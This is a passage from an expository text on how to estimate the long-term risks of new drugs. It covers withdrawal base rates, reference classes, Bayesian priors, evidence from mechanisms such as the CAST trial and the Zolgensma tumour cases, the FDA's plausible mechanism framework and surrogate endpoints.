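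Bindel and Seifert (2026), in *US postmarketed drug removals*, reviewed 166 drugs that left the American market. They argue that the number of withdrawals reflects not only toxicity but also how widely doctors prescribed a drug, what alternatives existed and how much risk regulators would tolerate. Cancer drugs appear less often than one might expect, probably because patients with few options accept more danger. Doxylamine, for nausea in pregnancy, left the market in 1983 after lawsuits over birth defects, but later research disproved the link and the drug came back. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* criticizes withdrawal counts on similar grounds and proposes counting boxed warnings instead, but boxed warnings have problems too, as the ACE inhibitors show.

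Regulators in different countries also disagree about which products to withdraw. Of the 462 withdrawn products that Onakpoya and colleagues found, 179 were withdrawn in only one country and 43 worldwide. Case reports were the evidence for 71% of the withdrawals, and doctors' reports tend to miss harms that look like ordinary illness. If such harms also appear late, the base rates are more likely to be too low than too high.

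### Similar to what?

Every base rate depends on which treatments count as similar, and a new treatment belongs to many groups. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference-class problem.

Grouping a new GLP-1 drug for weight loss by how it works gives a much more reassuring prior than grouping it with past obesity drugs. *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) lists 25 obesity drugs withdrawn between 1964 and 2009, but 22 of them acted on monoamines, chemical messengers in the brain such as serotonin and dopamine. Those that made nerve cells release more monoamines were mostly withdrawn because people abused them, and those that slowed the removal of monoamines were mostly withdrawn because they damaged the heart or its valves. GLP-1 drugs work differently, and people with diabetes have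 taken them since 2005.

The review also covers only the drugs that failed and omits the number of obesity drugs that regulators approved, so it cannot supply a base rate by itself. A different mechanism does not guarantee safety. Rimonabant, which acted on the brain's cannabis receptors, is also on the list, and was withdrawn over psychiatric harm soon after its launch in 2006.

The choice of comparison group matters even more for gene therapy. In 2017, someone assessing Skysona could have compared it with all new drugs, of which a few per cent are withdrawn. They could also have used earlier trials that treated an inherited immune deficiency with an older type of virus, in which at least 5 of 20 boys developed leukaemia, or treatments that used the same newer type as Skysona, whose record was good but short. By 2025, 15% of Skysona patients had developed blood cancer, a rate closer to that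 of the older viruses than to the figures for the other two groups.

A narrow group of earlier drugs is more relevant but usually small, while a broad group is larger but may include many drugs that have little in common with the new one. No formula determines which group to use, but a doctor can use several and weight each by how likely it is to be the right comparison.

Suppose the doctor has three comparisons for the heart pill and a late cancer, with invented figures. Among all new drugs, 1% cause such a cancer. Among older drugs of the same class, the doctor puts the figure at 0.2%. But the pill also has a chemical feature in common with a small group of drugs, 16% of which caused cancer. Nobody knows whether that feature was to blame, so the doctor gives this group a weight of only 10%, with 60% for the drug class and 30% for new drugs in general:

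0.30 × 1% + 0.60 × 0.2% + 0.10 × 16% = 0.30% + 0.12% + 1.60% ≈ 2%

Four-fifths of the total comes from the comparison with the smallest weight, so it makes sense for researchers to focus on the chemical feature. Showing that the feature is harmless would lower the prior to about 0.5%, and showing that it caused the harm would raise it to 16%. Good enough knowledge of mechanism can shift a prior this way.

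### What an older relative can tell you

The closest thing to long-term data on a new drug is long experience with a related one. Among 174 biologics approved in the United States and Europe, the first drug in a class had a first safety action at 3.7 times the rate of later drugs in that class. *The role of Periodic Safety Update Reports*, a study of European reviews of biologics, similarly found that regulators acted more often on cancer and immune drugs, many of which had unique targets, than on hormones such as insulin, with which doctors had long experience.

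Part of that advantage may come from how warnings are counted. A later drug often goes on sale with its predecessor's warnings already on the label, so regulators have fewer to add. Those early warnings still help patients, who know about the harms in advance.

How far the relative's record should reassure anyone depends on how likely the new drug is to behave like it. Suppose a relative has been in use for twenty years, and the chance that it causes a late cancer is now only 0.1%. The doctor is 80% sure that the new pill resembles it in this respect, and otherwise falls back on the 2% prior:

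0.80 × 0.1% + 0.20 × 2% = 0.48%

Another twenty years without long-term harm from the related drug would barely lower the new pill's estimated risk. Even if the related drug's risk fell to zero, the new pill would still have a 0.4% chance of long-term harm, entirely because the two drugs might differ.

Drugs of the same type sometimes differ in safety. Doctors had prescribed statins, the main cholesterol drugs, for about a decade when a new one, cerivastatin, destroyed some users' muscles. Bindel and Seifert count 13 COX inhibitors, a family of painkillers, that left the American market, 12 of them for safety reasons that varied between drugs. They explain that drugs with the same main action can differ in how the body breaks them down and in what else they affect.

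### Putting a prior on a risk when nobody has been harmed

So far the prior has been the chance that a drug causes any harm. A doctor may also want a prior over the size of the risk, which a short trial can update.

Statisticians often use a beta distribution for this. It has two numbers, a and b, and it works as if the doctor had already seen a cases among a + b patients. After a trial of n people with no cases, the average risk becomes

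a / (a + b + n)

People who want to assume nothing often pick the uniform prior, a = 1 and b = 1, which makes every risk from 0% to 100% equally likely. After no cases in 3,000 people, it gives an estimated risk of 1/3,002, or about 333 cases per million users within six months.

An informed prior could come from an older, related drug. Suppose 1 of 10,000 patients on the older drug had liver failure within six months. The doctor thinks the two drugs are only loosely alike and therefore counts each of the 10,000 as a tenth of a patient on the new pill. That makes 0.1 cases among 1,000 patients, so a = 0.1 and b = 999.9. After the trial, the average risk is 0.1/4,000, or 25 per million.

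| Prior (a, b) | Average risk before the trial | Cases per million after none in 3,000 | 95% sure the risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 (uniform) | 1 in 2 | 333 | 998 per million |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 in 2 | 167 | 640 per million |
| 1, 999 | 1 in 1,000 | 250 | 749 per million |
| 1, 9,999 | 1 in 10,000 | 77 | 230 per million |
| 0.1, 999.9 | 1 in 10,000 | 25 | 145 per million |

Before any data, the uniform prior assumes an even chance that the pill destroys the livers of more than half its users, which nobody believes of a drug that has reached a large trial. The prior looks neutral because its 95% limit nearly matches the rule of three, which gives 1,000 per million.

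The last two rows start from the same average risk, but after the trial their averages differ by a factor of three. With a = 1 and b = 9,999, the doctor is fairly sure that the risk is around 1 in 10,000, and a clean trial of 3,000 does little to change that. With a = 0.1 and b = 999.9, the doctor thinks the pill is probably harmless, with a better than even chance that the risk is under 1 in a million, but allows a 2.4% chance that it is above 1 in 1,000. The trial nearly rules out a risk that high, so the average falls further.

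Winkler and colleagues show that supposedly neutral priors can give very different results when there are no cases. Statisticians have defended the table's first two priors, and a third with a and b set to zero, as expressing ignorance. With no cases among 10 patients, the 95% limit ranges from almost zero to 24%, depending on which prior of this kind is used. Winkler and colleagues conclude that such priors are not really uninformative here, and that researchers should use what they know when choosing a prior.

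Their own example of a prior shows that this is harder than it sounds. For the new contrast agent described earlier, they assume an average risk equal to the old agent's, 15 in 10,000, and a 95% chance that the risk is below five times that. The beta distribution that fits these two assumptions has a = 0.042 and b = 27.96. After 167 patients without a reaction, the average risk falls to 2.2 in 10,000, about a seventh of the old agent's.

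That is a large fall for a clean result that, as shown earlier, is only weak evidence. It happens because the fitted curve gives even odds that the new agent's risk is below about 1 in 700 million, which few radiologists would accept, even though the two judgements behind the curve sound modest. Another curve with the same starting average, a = 1.5 and b = 998.5, falls only from 0.15% to 0.13%. Anyone who sets a prior from one or two judgements should check what else it implies.

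Browne and Eddings responded in *Letters to the Editor*. For people unwilling to use a prior, Browne suggested 3/(n + 1.7), which is more accurate in small samples. Winkler and colleagues replied that prior knowledge matters most when the sample is small. They also noted that Browne had misstated the exact formula for the limit, and said this supported his point that few people know it.

In a letter, Eddings proposed leaving out the prior and reporting how well each possible risk fits the data. One could keep every risk under which the clean result is at least an eighth as probable as it would be under zero risk. For the heart pill, those are the risks up to about 690 per million. Winkler, who replied only to this letter, agreed that researchers should publish such figures but said they were not enough, since people usually have to make a decision and need the probability of each risk. He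 wanted researchers to commit to a prior and show how the answer changes under other reasonable ones. Eddings had already accepted that decisions need realistic priors, so the two disagreed about little.

### Why a pessimistic prior isn't the safe choice

Using the uniform prior out of suspicion of medicines can lead people to refuse a pill that would help them. Over six months, the pill prevents about 50 heart attacks among a million low-risk users and 500 among a million middle-risk users. Suppose that a liver failure is as bad as a heart attack and that there are no other harms. Low-risk users should then refuse the pill if the expected number of liver failures is 333, the uniform prior's average, but take it if the number is 25. If middle-risk users went by the upper limit of about 1,000, they would refuse the pill too and have about 500 more heart attacks, although they would be better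 off taking it even by the uniform prior's average.

A pessimistic prior also distorts plans for further research. Suppose the maker is considering following another 10,000 people for six months. The chance that the study will record at least one liver failure is 77% under the uniform prior and 12% under the informed one. A planner who exaggerates the risk therefore also exaggerates the study's power to detect it, and may settle for a study that is much too small. For this sort of reason, Winkler and colleagues advise against building caution into the estimate. They would rather state what is known, with its full uncertainty, and let people apply caution openly when they decide how bad each outcome would be.

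### What the FDA asks of an informed prior

One danger of informed priors is that a company will choose one that favors its treatment. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026) deals mostly with trials that borrow earlier results to help show a benefit, but most of its recommendations make as much sense for harms.

A company should specify its prior in the trial's protocol and give strong reasons for borrowing outside information. It should review all the relevant evidence, including evidence against its case, and explain why it left out any source. For harms, that would mean including related treatments that hurt people as well as those that did not. The company should also consider how good and how recent the data are, and how closely the earlier patients and treatment match the new ones.

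The borrowed information should then usually be discounted. In an example from the FDA, a drug has already been tested in adults. If the adult results went into a children's trial at full weight, they could meet the usual test of success before any child had taken part. One remedy is to count each earlier patient as a fraction of a new one, as the doctor did with the heart pill's relative. Another is to mix several priors, weighting each by how likely its source is to apply, much like the three comparisons for the late cancer.

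The draft also asks companies to state how many patients' worth of data the prior represents. For the informed prior on liver failure this is 1,000, a third of the trial's size. That number isn't enough by itself, because the prior with a = 1 and b = 999 also represents 1,000 patients but gives ten times as many expected cases. Companies should also report the average risk that the prior implies and repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors.

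Some methods give the prior less weight when the new data conflict with it, which protects against a bad prior. This works for liver failure, because a trial with several cases would show that a prior was too optimistic. But a six-month trial provides no data on cancers in the eighth year, so these methods can't correct a wrong prior about them. For the late cancer, analysts should publish the whole range, from 0.2% for the drug class to 16% for the chemical group, and explain why they chose the weights that produced 2%.

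## How much can knowledge of the mechanism tell us?

Most of the doctor's 2% estimate for a late cancer comes from a 10% chance that one of the heart pill's chemical features is dangerous. Researchers can investigate that feature in a laboratory, without waiting for patients to fall ill, by studying the mechanism, the chain of steps in the body through which a treatment helps or harms.

### What a mechanism adds

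Suppose a toxicologist exposes human cells to the pill and looks for damage to their DNA. If the feature causes cancer, the test has a 90% chance of finding damage. If the feature is harmless, the chance is 10%. Finding damage raises the probability that the feature is to blame from 10% to 50%:

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.50

The estimated risk of a late cancer then rises from 2% to about 8%, halfway between the 16% risk if the feature is the cause and the 0.5% risk if it is harmless. Finding no damage lowers the estimate to about 0.7%.

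Knowing the mechanism also helps researchers decide where and when to look for side effects. Proton pump inhibitors, commonly used for heartburn, reduce stomach acid. Acid kills bacteria and helps the body take up calcium, so doctors can expect some infections and, after years of use, some fractures. Perez Gonzalez and Rocca, in *Evidence of biological mechanisms and health predictions*, point out that fractures are a particular concern for women past the menopause, who are prone to losing bone. Their doctors can measure bone density long before a fracture occurs.

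The arthritis drug benoxaprofen shows what can happen when nobody uses knowledge of how a drug behaves in the body in time. Its trials mostly enrolled younger adults, but older people clear the drug much more slowly, so it built up in their bodies. Its maker withdrew it in 1982 after reports of deaths from liver and kidney failure.

Knowing the mechanism can also justify applying a finding about one product to another. If two drugs share the step that does the damage, harm from the first is a warning about the second, even if nobody has yet fallen ill after taking the second.

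### No known mechanism, or a known reason why not

When scientists say there is no known mechanism by which a treatment could cause long-term harm, they are describing what they have worked out so far. If, for example, they foresee the mechanism behind 30% of late harms before any patient suffers them, and wrongly suspect 5% of harmless drugs, then the lack of a known mechanism should lower an estimated 2% chance of late harm only to about 1.5%. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill wrote in 1965 that what is plausible "depends upon the biological knowledge of the day". In the 1840s, doctors rejected Ignaz Semmelweis's evidence that handwashing prevented deadly infections after childbirth, partly because no theory they accepted could explain it.

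A known reason why a harm cannot occur is much stronger evidence. The body halves the amount of many painkillers in the blood every six hours or so, which leaves about a thousandth of a dose after two and a half days. For one dose to cause illness ten years later, it would have to leave some lasting change behind, such as altered DNA, dead cells that the body cannot replace or a new immune response. Researchers can test for each of these. Suppose that 90% of a 2% estimate comes from harms that require the drug or its damage to persist, and that researchers are 95% sure that neither does. The estimate falls to about 0.3%:

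2% × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.29%

This argument doesn't apply to the heart pill, because someone who takes a pill every day always has some of it in the body. A treatment can also cause lasting changes in someone other than the patient. The mothers' bodies cleared DES, the synthetic oestrogen, long before their daughters were born, but it had already altered the daughters' developing tissue. Cells break down the mRNA in a vaccine within days or weeks, but the immune response remains, as intended. Researchers looking for late harms from these vaccines therefore have good reason to concentrate on the immune system.

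A treatment that can't cause harm in one way may still cause it in another. Penicillin kills bacteria by attacking their cell walls, which human cells don't have, so it can't harm people in the same way, but it still kills some people through allergic reactions.

### Why evidence-based medicine ranks mechanism low

Evidence-based medicine is a movement, dating from the early 1990s, to get doctors to base treatment on the best available research. Its followers rank randomised trials near the top of the types of evidence and reasoning from mechanisms near the bottom. *The EBM+ movement* (Wilde, 2023) quotes a textbook that advises readers to stop reading a study if it wasn't randomised.

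Reasoning from mechanisms has a poor record. Surgeons put grommets, tiny tubes, into the eardrums of children with glue ear because they expected the tubes to drain the trapped fluid. According to Wilde, researchers now think that grommets don't help. The philosopher Jeremy Howick has collected other examples of treatments that doctors recommended on similar grounds but that proved useless or harmful.

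One explanation for this record is that a neat biological story persuades people too easily, so they stop checking. Another is that knowledge of the body is incomplete. If a prediction depends on five steps and a doctor is 90% sure of each, the chance that all five hold is only 59%, if the steps are independent. Even if all five hold, the treatment may set off some other process that cancels or outweighs the expected effect. Philosophers call this masking. The philosopher Miriam Solomon says that accounts of mechanisms "often give an illusion of a complete, often linear, narrative".

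A randomised trial avoids these problems because it measures the overall effect of every process the treatment sets off, including unknown ones. Researchers can therefore learn that a drug works even if they are wrong about how it works.

### The drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats

In a well-known case involving drugs for an irregular heartbeat, doctors relied on a plausible mechanism and were wrong. In the 1980s, they knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so doctors reasoned that the drugs would prevent deaths, and many prescribed them. Some thought it would be unethical to give patients a placebo instead.

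The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this reasoning. The investigators first gave the drugs to people who had survived a heart attack, and randomised only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed, so the intended mechanism had already worked in every participant. Participants then took either the drug that had worked for them or a placebo, for an average of ten months.

In the drug group, 63 of 755 people died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%), or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. The investigators attributed 43 deaths on the drugs and 16 on placebo to an irregular heartbeat, which the drugs should have prevented. In a follow-up trial of a third drug, moricizine, 17 of 665 people who took it died or had a cardiac arrest within the first two weeks, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it.

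The usual explanation is that the drugs slow the electrical signal that makes the heart beat. In heart muscle with a poor blood supply, this can make the signal circle back on itself and start a fatal rhythm. Cardiologists knew that these drugs could disturb the heartbeat, but they underestimated how often that would kill people who had no serious rhythm problem beforehand.

The doctors were right that extra heartbeats predicted death and that the drugs suppressed them. Because they had verified those two steps, it seemed safe to assume that suppressing the beats would save lives, but they had never tested this.

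### Do causal claims need both kinds of evidence?

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed that to establish that a treatment causes an effect, researchers normally have to establish both that the two are correlated and that some mechanism connects them. Others now call this the Russo-Williamson thesis. Wilde explains that they drew on Hill, who listed nine things to consider before deciding that an association is causal, including its strength and whether it fits what scientists know about the biology of the disease.

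Supporters of the thesis argue that trials alone can mislead. Random assignment will probably spread any one trait evenly between the groups, but people differ in so many traits that, as the philosopher John Worrall points out, some trait will almost certainly be uneven. This objection is weaker than it looks because a trial's margin of error already allows for the combined effect of all those chance differences.

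Their homeopathy example is more convincing. One analysis of pooled trials found that homeopathic remedies did better than placebo. Many of these remedies contain no molecules of the supposed active ingredient, so most scientists suspected flaws in the trials rather than concluding that the remedies work. In Bayesian terms, the scientists' prior was very low, and a moderately favourable result wasn't enough to overcome it.

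The thesis requires only good reason to believe that some mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details. Critics can point out that for some seventy years doctors knew that aspirin relieved pain without knowing how, but this doesn't refute the thesis, because many large, careful trials can provide good reason to believe that a mechanism exists. The thesis is then much less demanding, since convincing trials can satisfy both halves of it.

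Requiring both kinds of evidence for a harm could delay a response by years, because doctors may see the first cases before biologists can explain them, or biologists may find a worrying mechanism before any cases appear.

### Looser standards for harms than for benefits

The philosopher Barbara Osimani argues that researchers should not demand the same evidence for harms as for benefits. In *Hunting side effects and explaining them* (2014), she asks whether the usual hierarchy of evidence should be reversed for side effects. Osimani and Mignini's *Causal Assessment of Pharmaceutical Treatments* (2015) uses the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's distinction between "clinching" methods, such as an ideal randomised trial, which prove their conclusions if their assumptions hold, and "vouching" methods, which only make a conclusion more probable. Osimani and Mignini prefer vouching methods for harms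 because evidence of harm comes in pieces over many years and people have to make decisions before it is complete.

Their example is a disputed link between paracetamol and asthma. They suggest that people may have discounted the evidence for it because they already thought the link unlikely, or because paracetamol had no good alternative, without saying so. The lack of an alternative is a good reason to keep using a drug, but it is not evidence about whether the drug causes asthma.

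Landes, Osimani and Poellinger, in *Epistemology of Causal Inference in Pharmacology*, calculate how sure a regulator needs to be before withdrawing a drug. Let B be what patients lose if the regulator withdraws a harmless drug, and L what they lose on balance if it keeps a harmful one on sale. If p is the probability that the drug is harmful, withdrawing it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × B, and keeping it has an expected loss of p × L. The two are equal when

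p = B / (B + L)

Among 1,000 low-risk users, the heart pill prevents 3 heart attacks over thirty years, and we count a cancer as equally bad. If a harmful pill would cause 10 cancers among them, then B is 3, L is 10 − 3 = 7, and the threshold is 30%. If it would cause 100 cancers, L is 97 and the threshold is 3%. The toxicologist's finding of DNA damage, which raises the probability of harm from 2% to 8%, would then be enough to take low-risk users off the pill before anyone had developed cancer. The 1,000 high-risk users, for whom the pill prevents 150 heart attacks, should keep taking it in either case.

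A weakness in the case for looser standards is that people can make up a mechanism for harm as easily as one for benefit. Almost any substance affects some process that somebody can connect to cancer or autism, so merely proposing a mechanism provides almost no evidence. A mechanism should change the estimate only if researchers have tested its steps, preferably in people and at the doses patients receive.

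### Combining weak evidence

Landes and colleagues propose combining different kinds of evidence in a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probabilities of several claims depend on one another. The top level is the hypothesis that the drug causes the harm. The second level contains what researchers would expect to find if that were true, such as more cases among users than non-users, more cases at higher doses and a mechanism. The third level contains the reports of actual studies. Each report is weighted by how reliable the study is and how relevant it is to patients. For example, a careful experiment on mice may be very reliable but not very relevant.

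They take their treatment of reliability from the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann. Suppose the toxicologist's laboratory has a 50% chance of being unreliable, and an unreliable laboratory reports DNA damage half the time whatever the truth. If the feature causes cancer, the chance of a report of damage is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70%. If it doesn't, the chance is 30%. The report then raises the probability that the feature causes cancer from 10% to 21%, compared with 50% for a laboratory that the doctor fully trusts.

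Suppose an animal test, as informative as the first, also points to cancer. The probability rises to 38% if a second laboratory of equally doubtful quality did the test, but only to 31% if the same laboratory did both, because one careless laboratory could have produced both results.

A regulator could use this method to act on several pieces of evidence when none would be convincing alone. The answer still depends on estimated probabilities. The clearest benefit is that people must state how much they trust each study and whether two studies could share the same error.

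### Ruling out is easier than ruling in

Perez Gonzalez and Rocca consider how a doctor can predict whether a drug that worked in a trial will work for a particular patient. To predict success from the mechanism, the doctor must know that the patient resembles the trial's participants in every way that matters, and medical knowledge is seldom that complete. Failure is easier to predict because one important difference is enough. For example, some people who receive repeated injections of botulinum toxin, which relaxes overactive muscles, develop antibodies that neutralise it. A doctor who finds those antibodies can expect the injections to work less well or not at all, even without knowing much else about the patient.

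Something unknown in the patient's body could make up for the difference, but Perez Gonzalez and Rocca think it very unlikely to do so exactly. The drug could still do some good without exact compensation, so this reasoning supports predicting a smaller benefit better than it supports predicting none.

They also accept that some predictions of success are fairly safe. Anaesthetic gases act on the channels nerve cells use to send signals, and these channels work in much the same way in nearly all animals. A doctor can therefore be confident that the gas will put an obese patient with diabetes to sleep, although no trial included anyone similar. How long the patient sleeps is harder to predict because body fat absorbs the gas and releases it slowly.

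Safety works the other way round, because a drug is safe only if it causes no serious harm of any kind. One mechanism of harm is enough to show that a drug is unsafe for a patient, but a doctor can't rule out every possible harm. For example, someone with a strong immune system may have little risk of pneumonia from a proton pump inhibitor but still suffer fractures from it. Doctors can therefore use mechanisms to rule out particular harms, as with the painkiller that soon leaves the body, but not to show that a drug is safe in general.

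### Zolgensma: when a theoretical risk became real

Spinal muscular atrophy is an inherited disease in which the nerve cells that control the muscles die. Most untreated children with the most severe form die or need permanent help with breathing before age two. Zolgensma, a gene therapy for children under two, uses an adeno-associated virus (AAV) to carry a working copy of the missing gene into their cells. The FDA approved it in May 2019.

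AAV leaves nearly all of the DNA it carries outside the patient's chromosomes, unlike the virus in Skysona, which is designed to insert its gene into the patient's DNA. But a small part of the DNA carried by AAV is inserted, and in 2001 researchers reported liver tumours in mice after AAV gene therapy. Later animal research showed that the inserted DNA could switch on nearby genes. The US label for Zolgensma listed a "theoretical risk" of tumours.

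On 5 November 2026 Novartis, which makes the gene therapy Zolgensma, said that nine patients had developed tumours. *Novartis reveals cancer cases possibly linked to gene therapy Zolgensma* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the company was responding to accounts of the cases from patient organisations. The FDA published a notice the next day. According to Newsroom America's *FDA Investigating Serious Risk of Malignancy Linked to Zolgensma Gene Therapy* (2026), the tumours were in the brain and nerves, in or near the spine, and in the kidney. Three involved GLI1, a gene that can cause cancer when it is overactive. In two of those, laboratories found DNA from the therapy, including the promoter, which switches a gene on, inside GLI1 or just in front of it. Investigators don't yet know why GLI1 was overactive in the third. Both children with the inserted DNA have been treated and remain under medical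 observation, according to trend.at's *Novartis meldet Tumorfälle nach Zolgensma-Behandlung* (2026).

### Why two cases can prove a mechanism

Zolgensma's DNA was inserted at the same gene, GLI1, in both tumours, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The DNA enters many of a child's cells, so a tumour that would have developed anyway might contain some of it. But people have about 20,000 genes, so if the DNA had landed at random in two unrelated tumours, the chance of the second insertion being at the same gene as the first would be about 1 in 20,000. Insertions favour some genes over others, but even if GLI1 were a hundred times as likely a site as the average gene, the chance would be 1 in 200. Biologists also already knew that GLI1 could cause cancer, and the inserted promoter could switch it on.

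Two children who had received other AAV therapies in experimental programmes provide further evidence. The gene therapy researcher Toni Cathomen describes them in a statement for the Science Media Center Germany. One, treated for the metabolic disease mucopolysaccharidosis type I, developed a brain tumour with an insertion in another cancer gene, PLAG1. The other, treated for Krabbe disease, developed a tumour near the spine in which inserted DNA had switched on GLI1. That inserted fragment contained only the sequences that control the therapeutic gene, not the gene itself. Cathomen (2026), in *Novartis meldet Tumorfälle nach Gentherapie Zolgensma*, concludes that the evidence for the two Zolgensma cases goes well beyond the tumours' appearance after treatment.

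The cases are awkward for the Russo-Williamson thesis because laboratory analysis of the tumours established the cause in two children, although nobody has shown that treated children develop more tumours than untreated ones. Roughly 200 in every million young children develop cancer each year, so doctors who followed 6,000 treated children for an average of four years would expect about five cancers even if the therapy had no effect. The nine reports may also include benign tumours. Supporters of the thesis could reply that it concerns general claims about a treatment, or that finding the same gene in several tumours is itself a kind of correlation.

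### Why nine reports give no rate

Novartis has treated more than 6,000 patients, so nine cases is about 1 in 670. Cathomen warns against treating this as the risk. Some of the tumours may have nothing to do with the therapy, some children have been followed for much longer than others, and laboratories haven't fully analysed every tumour. Doctors may also have failed to report some cases. Counting only the two confirmed insertions gives 1 in 3,000, but that leaves out tumours nobody has analysed and those that haven't appeared yet. Most of the children received the therapy less than seven years ago, and some of Skysona's cancers took longer than that to appear.

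The true risk could therefore be below 1 in 3,000 or well above 1 in 670. The vector DNA found in the tumours showed that the therapy can cause cancer, but finding out how often it does so will require counting the tumours among all treated children, analysing each one in the laboratory, and following the children for many more years.

The word "theoretical" on the label was accurate while no human case was known, but readers could easily take it to mean "negligible". Animal research had correctly predicted how the harm would occur, but the tumours in mice were in the liver, so doctors who relied on the mice would have concentrated on the wrong organ.

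The FDA still considers Zolgensma's benefits greater than its risks. Even if the therapy had caused all nine tumours, an infant with the most severe form of the disease would be far better off with it than with no treatment. But other treatments, nusinersen and risdiplam, are now available, and they don't carry the risk of inserting DNA into the patient's genome. Cathomen says doctors should discuss these alternatives with families when they explain the cancer risk.

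Knowing the mechanism also helps designers see what they could change. Cathomen suggests using different control sequences and the lowest dose that still works, both of which affect the number of tumours in animals. Nobody has yet shown that these changes reduce the risk in people.

### A warning for a product with no cases

The FDA also applied its warning to Itvisma, although nobody had reported a tumour in a patient given it. The agency had approved Itvisma less than a year earlier, in November 2025, for patients aged two and over. Itvisma contains the same virus and DNA as Zolgensma, but doctors inject it into the fluid around the spinal cord instead of into a vein.

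The lack of tumour reports so soon after Itvisma's approval is almost no evidence about whether it causes tumours, because they take months or years to develop. Its mechanism is much better evidence, because Itvisma contains the same promoter that switched on GLI1 in the Zolgensma patients.

A doctor can tell an Itvisma patient that the therapy could cause a tumour in the same way Zolgensma could, but not how likely that is. Itvisma patients are older, and their total dose is smaller than most infants receive with Zolgensma, which might make tumours rarer. But the injection delivers the virus straight to the nervous system, where several of the reported tumours grew.

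### The FDA's plausible mechanism framework

The FDA has also proposed using knowledge of mechanisms to approve treatments that very few people will receive. Prasad and Makary, the two officials who later made one main trial the agency's default, set out the idea in *FDA's New Plausible Mechanism Pathway*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2025. Their example was Baby K.J., a newborn with a rare genetic disorder. Researchers made a gene-editing therapy to correct his particular mutation, and no company can run a randomised trial of a treatment designed for one child.

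In February 2026 the FDA published a draft of *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework*. It covers gene editing and antisense oligonucleotides, which are short synthetic strands that bind to a patient's RNA, and might extend to other individualised therapies. A therapy has to meet five criteria. The disease must have a specific genetic, cellular or molecular cause, and the therapy must act on that cause or something close to it. Doctors must know how the disease develops without treatment. The developer must confirm that the therapy hit its target, and patients must improve.

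The law still requires "substantial evidence" that a treatment works. The FDA expects developers to meet this requirement with one small clinical study plus confirmatory evidence, which can include laboratory data on the mechanism. The study can compare patients with their own earlier condition or with records of untreated patients. Its results can also count as evidence for later versions of the therapy. If a gene editor works for several mutations in a gene, the developer can add a version for another mutation without first testing that version in a patient. The developer must show in the laboratory that the new version edits the intended site and check whether it also edits other sites.

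The reasoning is often sound for benefit. Suppose only 1 in 100 untreated children with a disease ever improve, and all three treated children do. If the treatment did nothing, the chance of this would be 1 in a million. But three patients provide almost no information about harm. If none of them develops cancer, the 95% upper confidence limit on the risk is still 63%.

Using evidence from an earlier version of a treatment to conclude that a new version is safe is also riskier than using it to extend a warning. To extend the Zolgensma warning to Itvisma, the FDA needed to know only that the two treatments share the step that causes tumours. To infer that a new version of a gene editor is safe because an earlier one was, a regulator needs to know that the two are alike in every way that could cause harm. The versions differ in the part that guides the editor to its place in the DNA, so the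 FDA asks for a new check on each one.

The agency acknowledges that it will have little safety data at approval, and will probably require companies to collect more afterwards. It may also require long-term follow-up for gene editing. According to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Outlines Plausible Mechanism Approval Pathway for Personalized Therapies* (2025), Prasad and Makary wrote in the article that, after approval, companies should find out whether the benefit lasts, look for edits in the wrong places, watch for other harms, and study how early treatment affects a child's growth and development.

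### What critics want changed

The International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology (ISPE), whose members study how drugs affect large populations, supports the framework but sent the FDA several pages of objections in April 2026. ISPE (2026) wants the agency to warn developers that a plausible mechanism, or proof that a therapy hit its target, is not enough to confirm that patients benefit. CAST supports that warning, because its drugs hit their target in every patient who entered the randomised comparison. ISPE also points out that there may be few untreated patients to compare against, because most people with rare diseases receive some care. It adds that the draft sets no limits on how far developers can apply evidence from one mutation to another.

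Two former FDA officials, Scott Gottlieb and Maarika Kimbrell, largely welcome the agency's plausible mechanism pathway, Craven (2026) reports in *Former officials propose changes to FDA's plausible mechanism pathway*. But they want the FDA to specify how alike two versions of a medicine must be before safety and effectiveness data from one can count for the other. They say this matters most when the original data may come from a single child. They also ask whether the FDA will treat all the versions as one medicine or approve each separately.

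The FDA may change or drop the policy now that Prasad and Makary have left. BioSpace's *Post-Makary, new rare disease framework faces fresh uncertainty* describes the future of Makary's initiatives as uncertain. The guidance was still a draft in June 2026.

Whatever happens to the framework, follow-up of any new treatment would improve if its length matched the biology of the risk, as ISPE suggests. An edit to a patient's DNA is permanent and could lead to cancer decades later, so doctors would need to follow that patient for life. An antisense drug wears off over weeks or months, so doctors could concentrate on the treatment period and the time soon after it, unless they found signs of lasting damage.

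## Can early results predict lasting benefit?

The figures for the heart pill's benefit are based on a fall in cholesterol, because its trial recorded too few heart attacks to measure the effect on them directly. This assumes that lower cholesterol will lead to fewer heart attacks and that the benefit will last for thirty years, and either assumption could be wrong.

A fading benefit could change the decision for middle-risk users. If the pill's effect halves every five years, it prevents about 7 heart attacks among 1,000 of them over thirty years instead of 30. If it also gives 10 of them cancer, they would be better off without it. High-risk users would still gain, with about 36 heart attacks prevented instead of 150.

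### What makes a good surrogate

A surrogate endpoint has to do more than predict the outcome. Grey hair predicts death, but dyeing it doesn't help anyone live longer. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter condition, which researchers still use. Among people with the same surrogate value and the same relevant characteristics, such as age, those who took the treatment must have the same chances of each outcome as those who did not. In symbols,

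Y ⊥ W | S, X

where Y is the final outcome, W is the treatment, S is the surrogate, X is the person's characteristics before treatment, and ⊥ means "is independent of". In practice, the treatment has to affect the outcome only through the surrogate. If the pill protects the heart solely by lowering cholesterol, a person with a given cholesterol level faces the same risk with or without the pill.

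Researchers usually learn how the surrogate relates to the outcome from an older study of other people, so that relationship also has to be the same in the new setting. Lowering cholesterol may have prevented many heart attacks among middle-aged smokers in the 1980s, but it may prevent fewer among people who don't smoke and already take other heart drugs.

### Better surrogate, worse outcome

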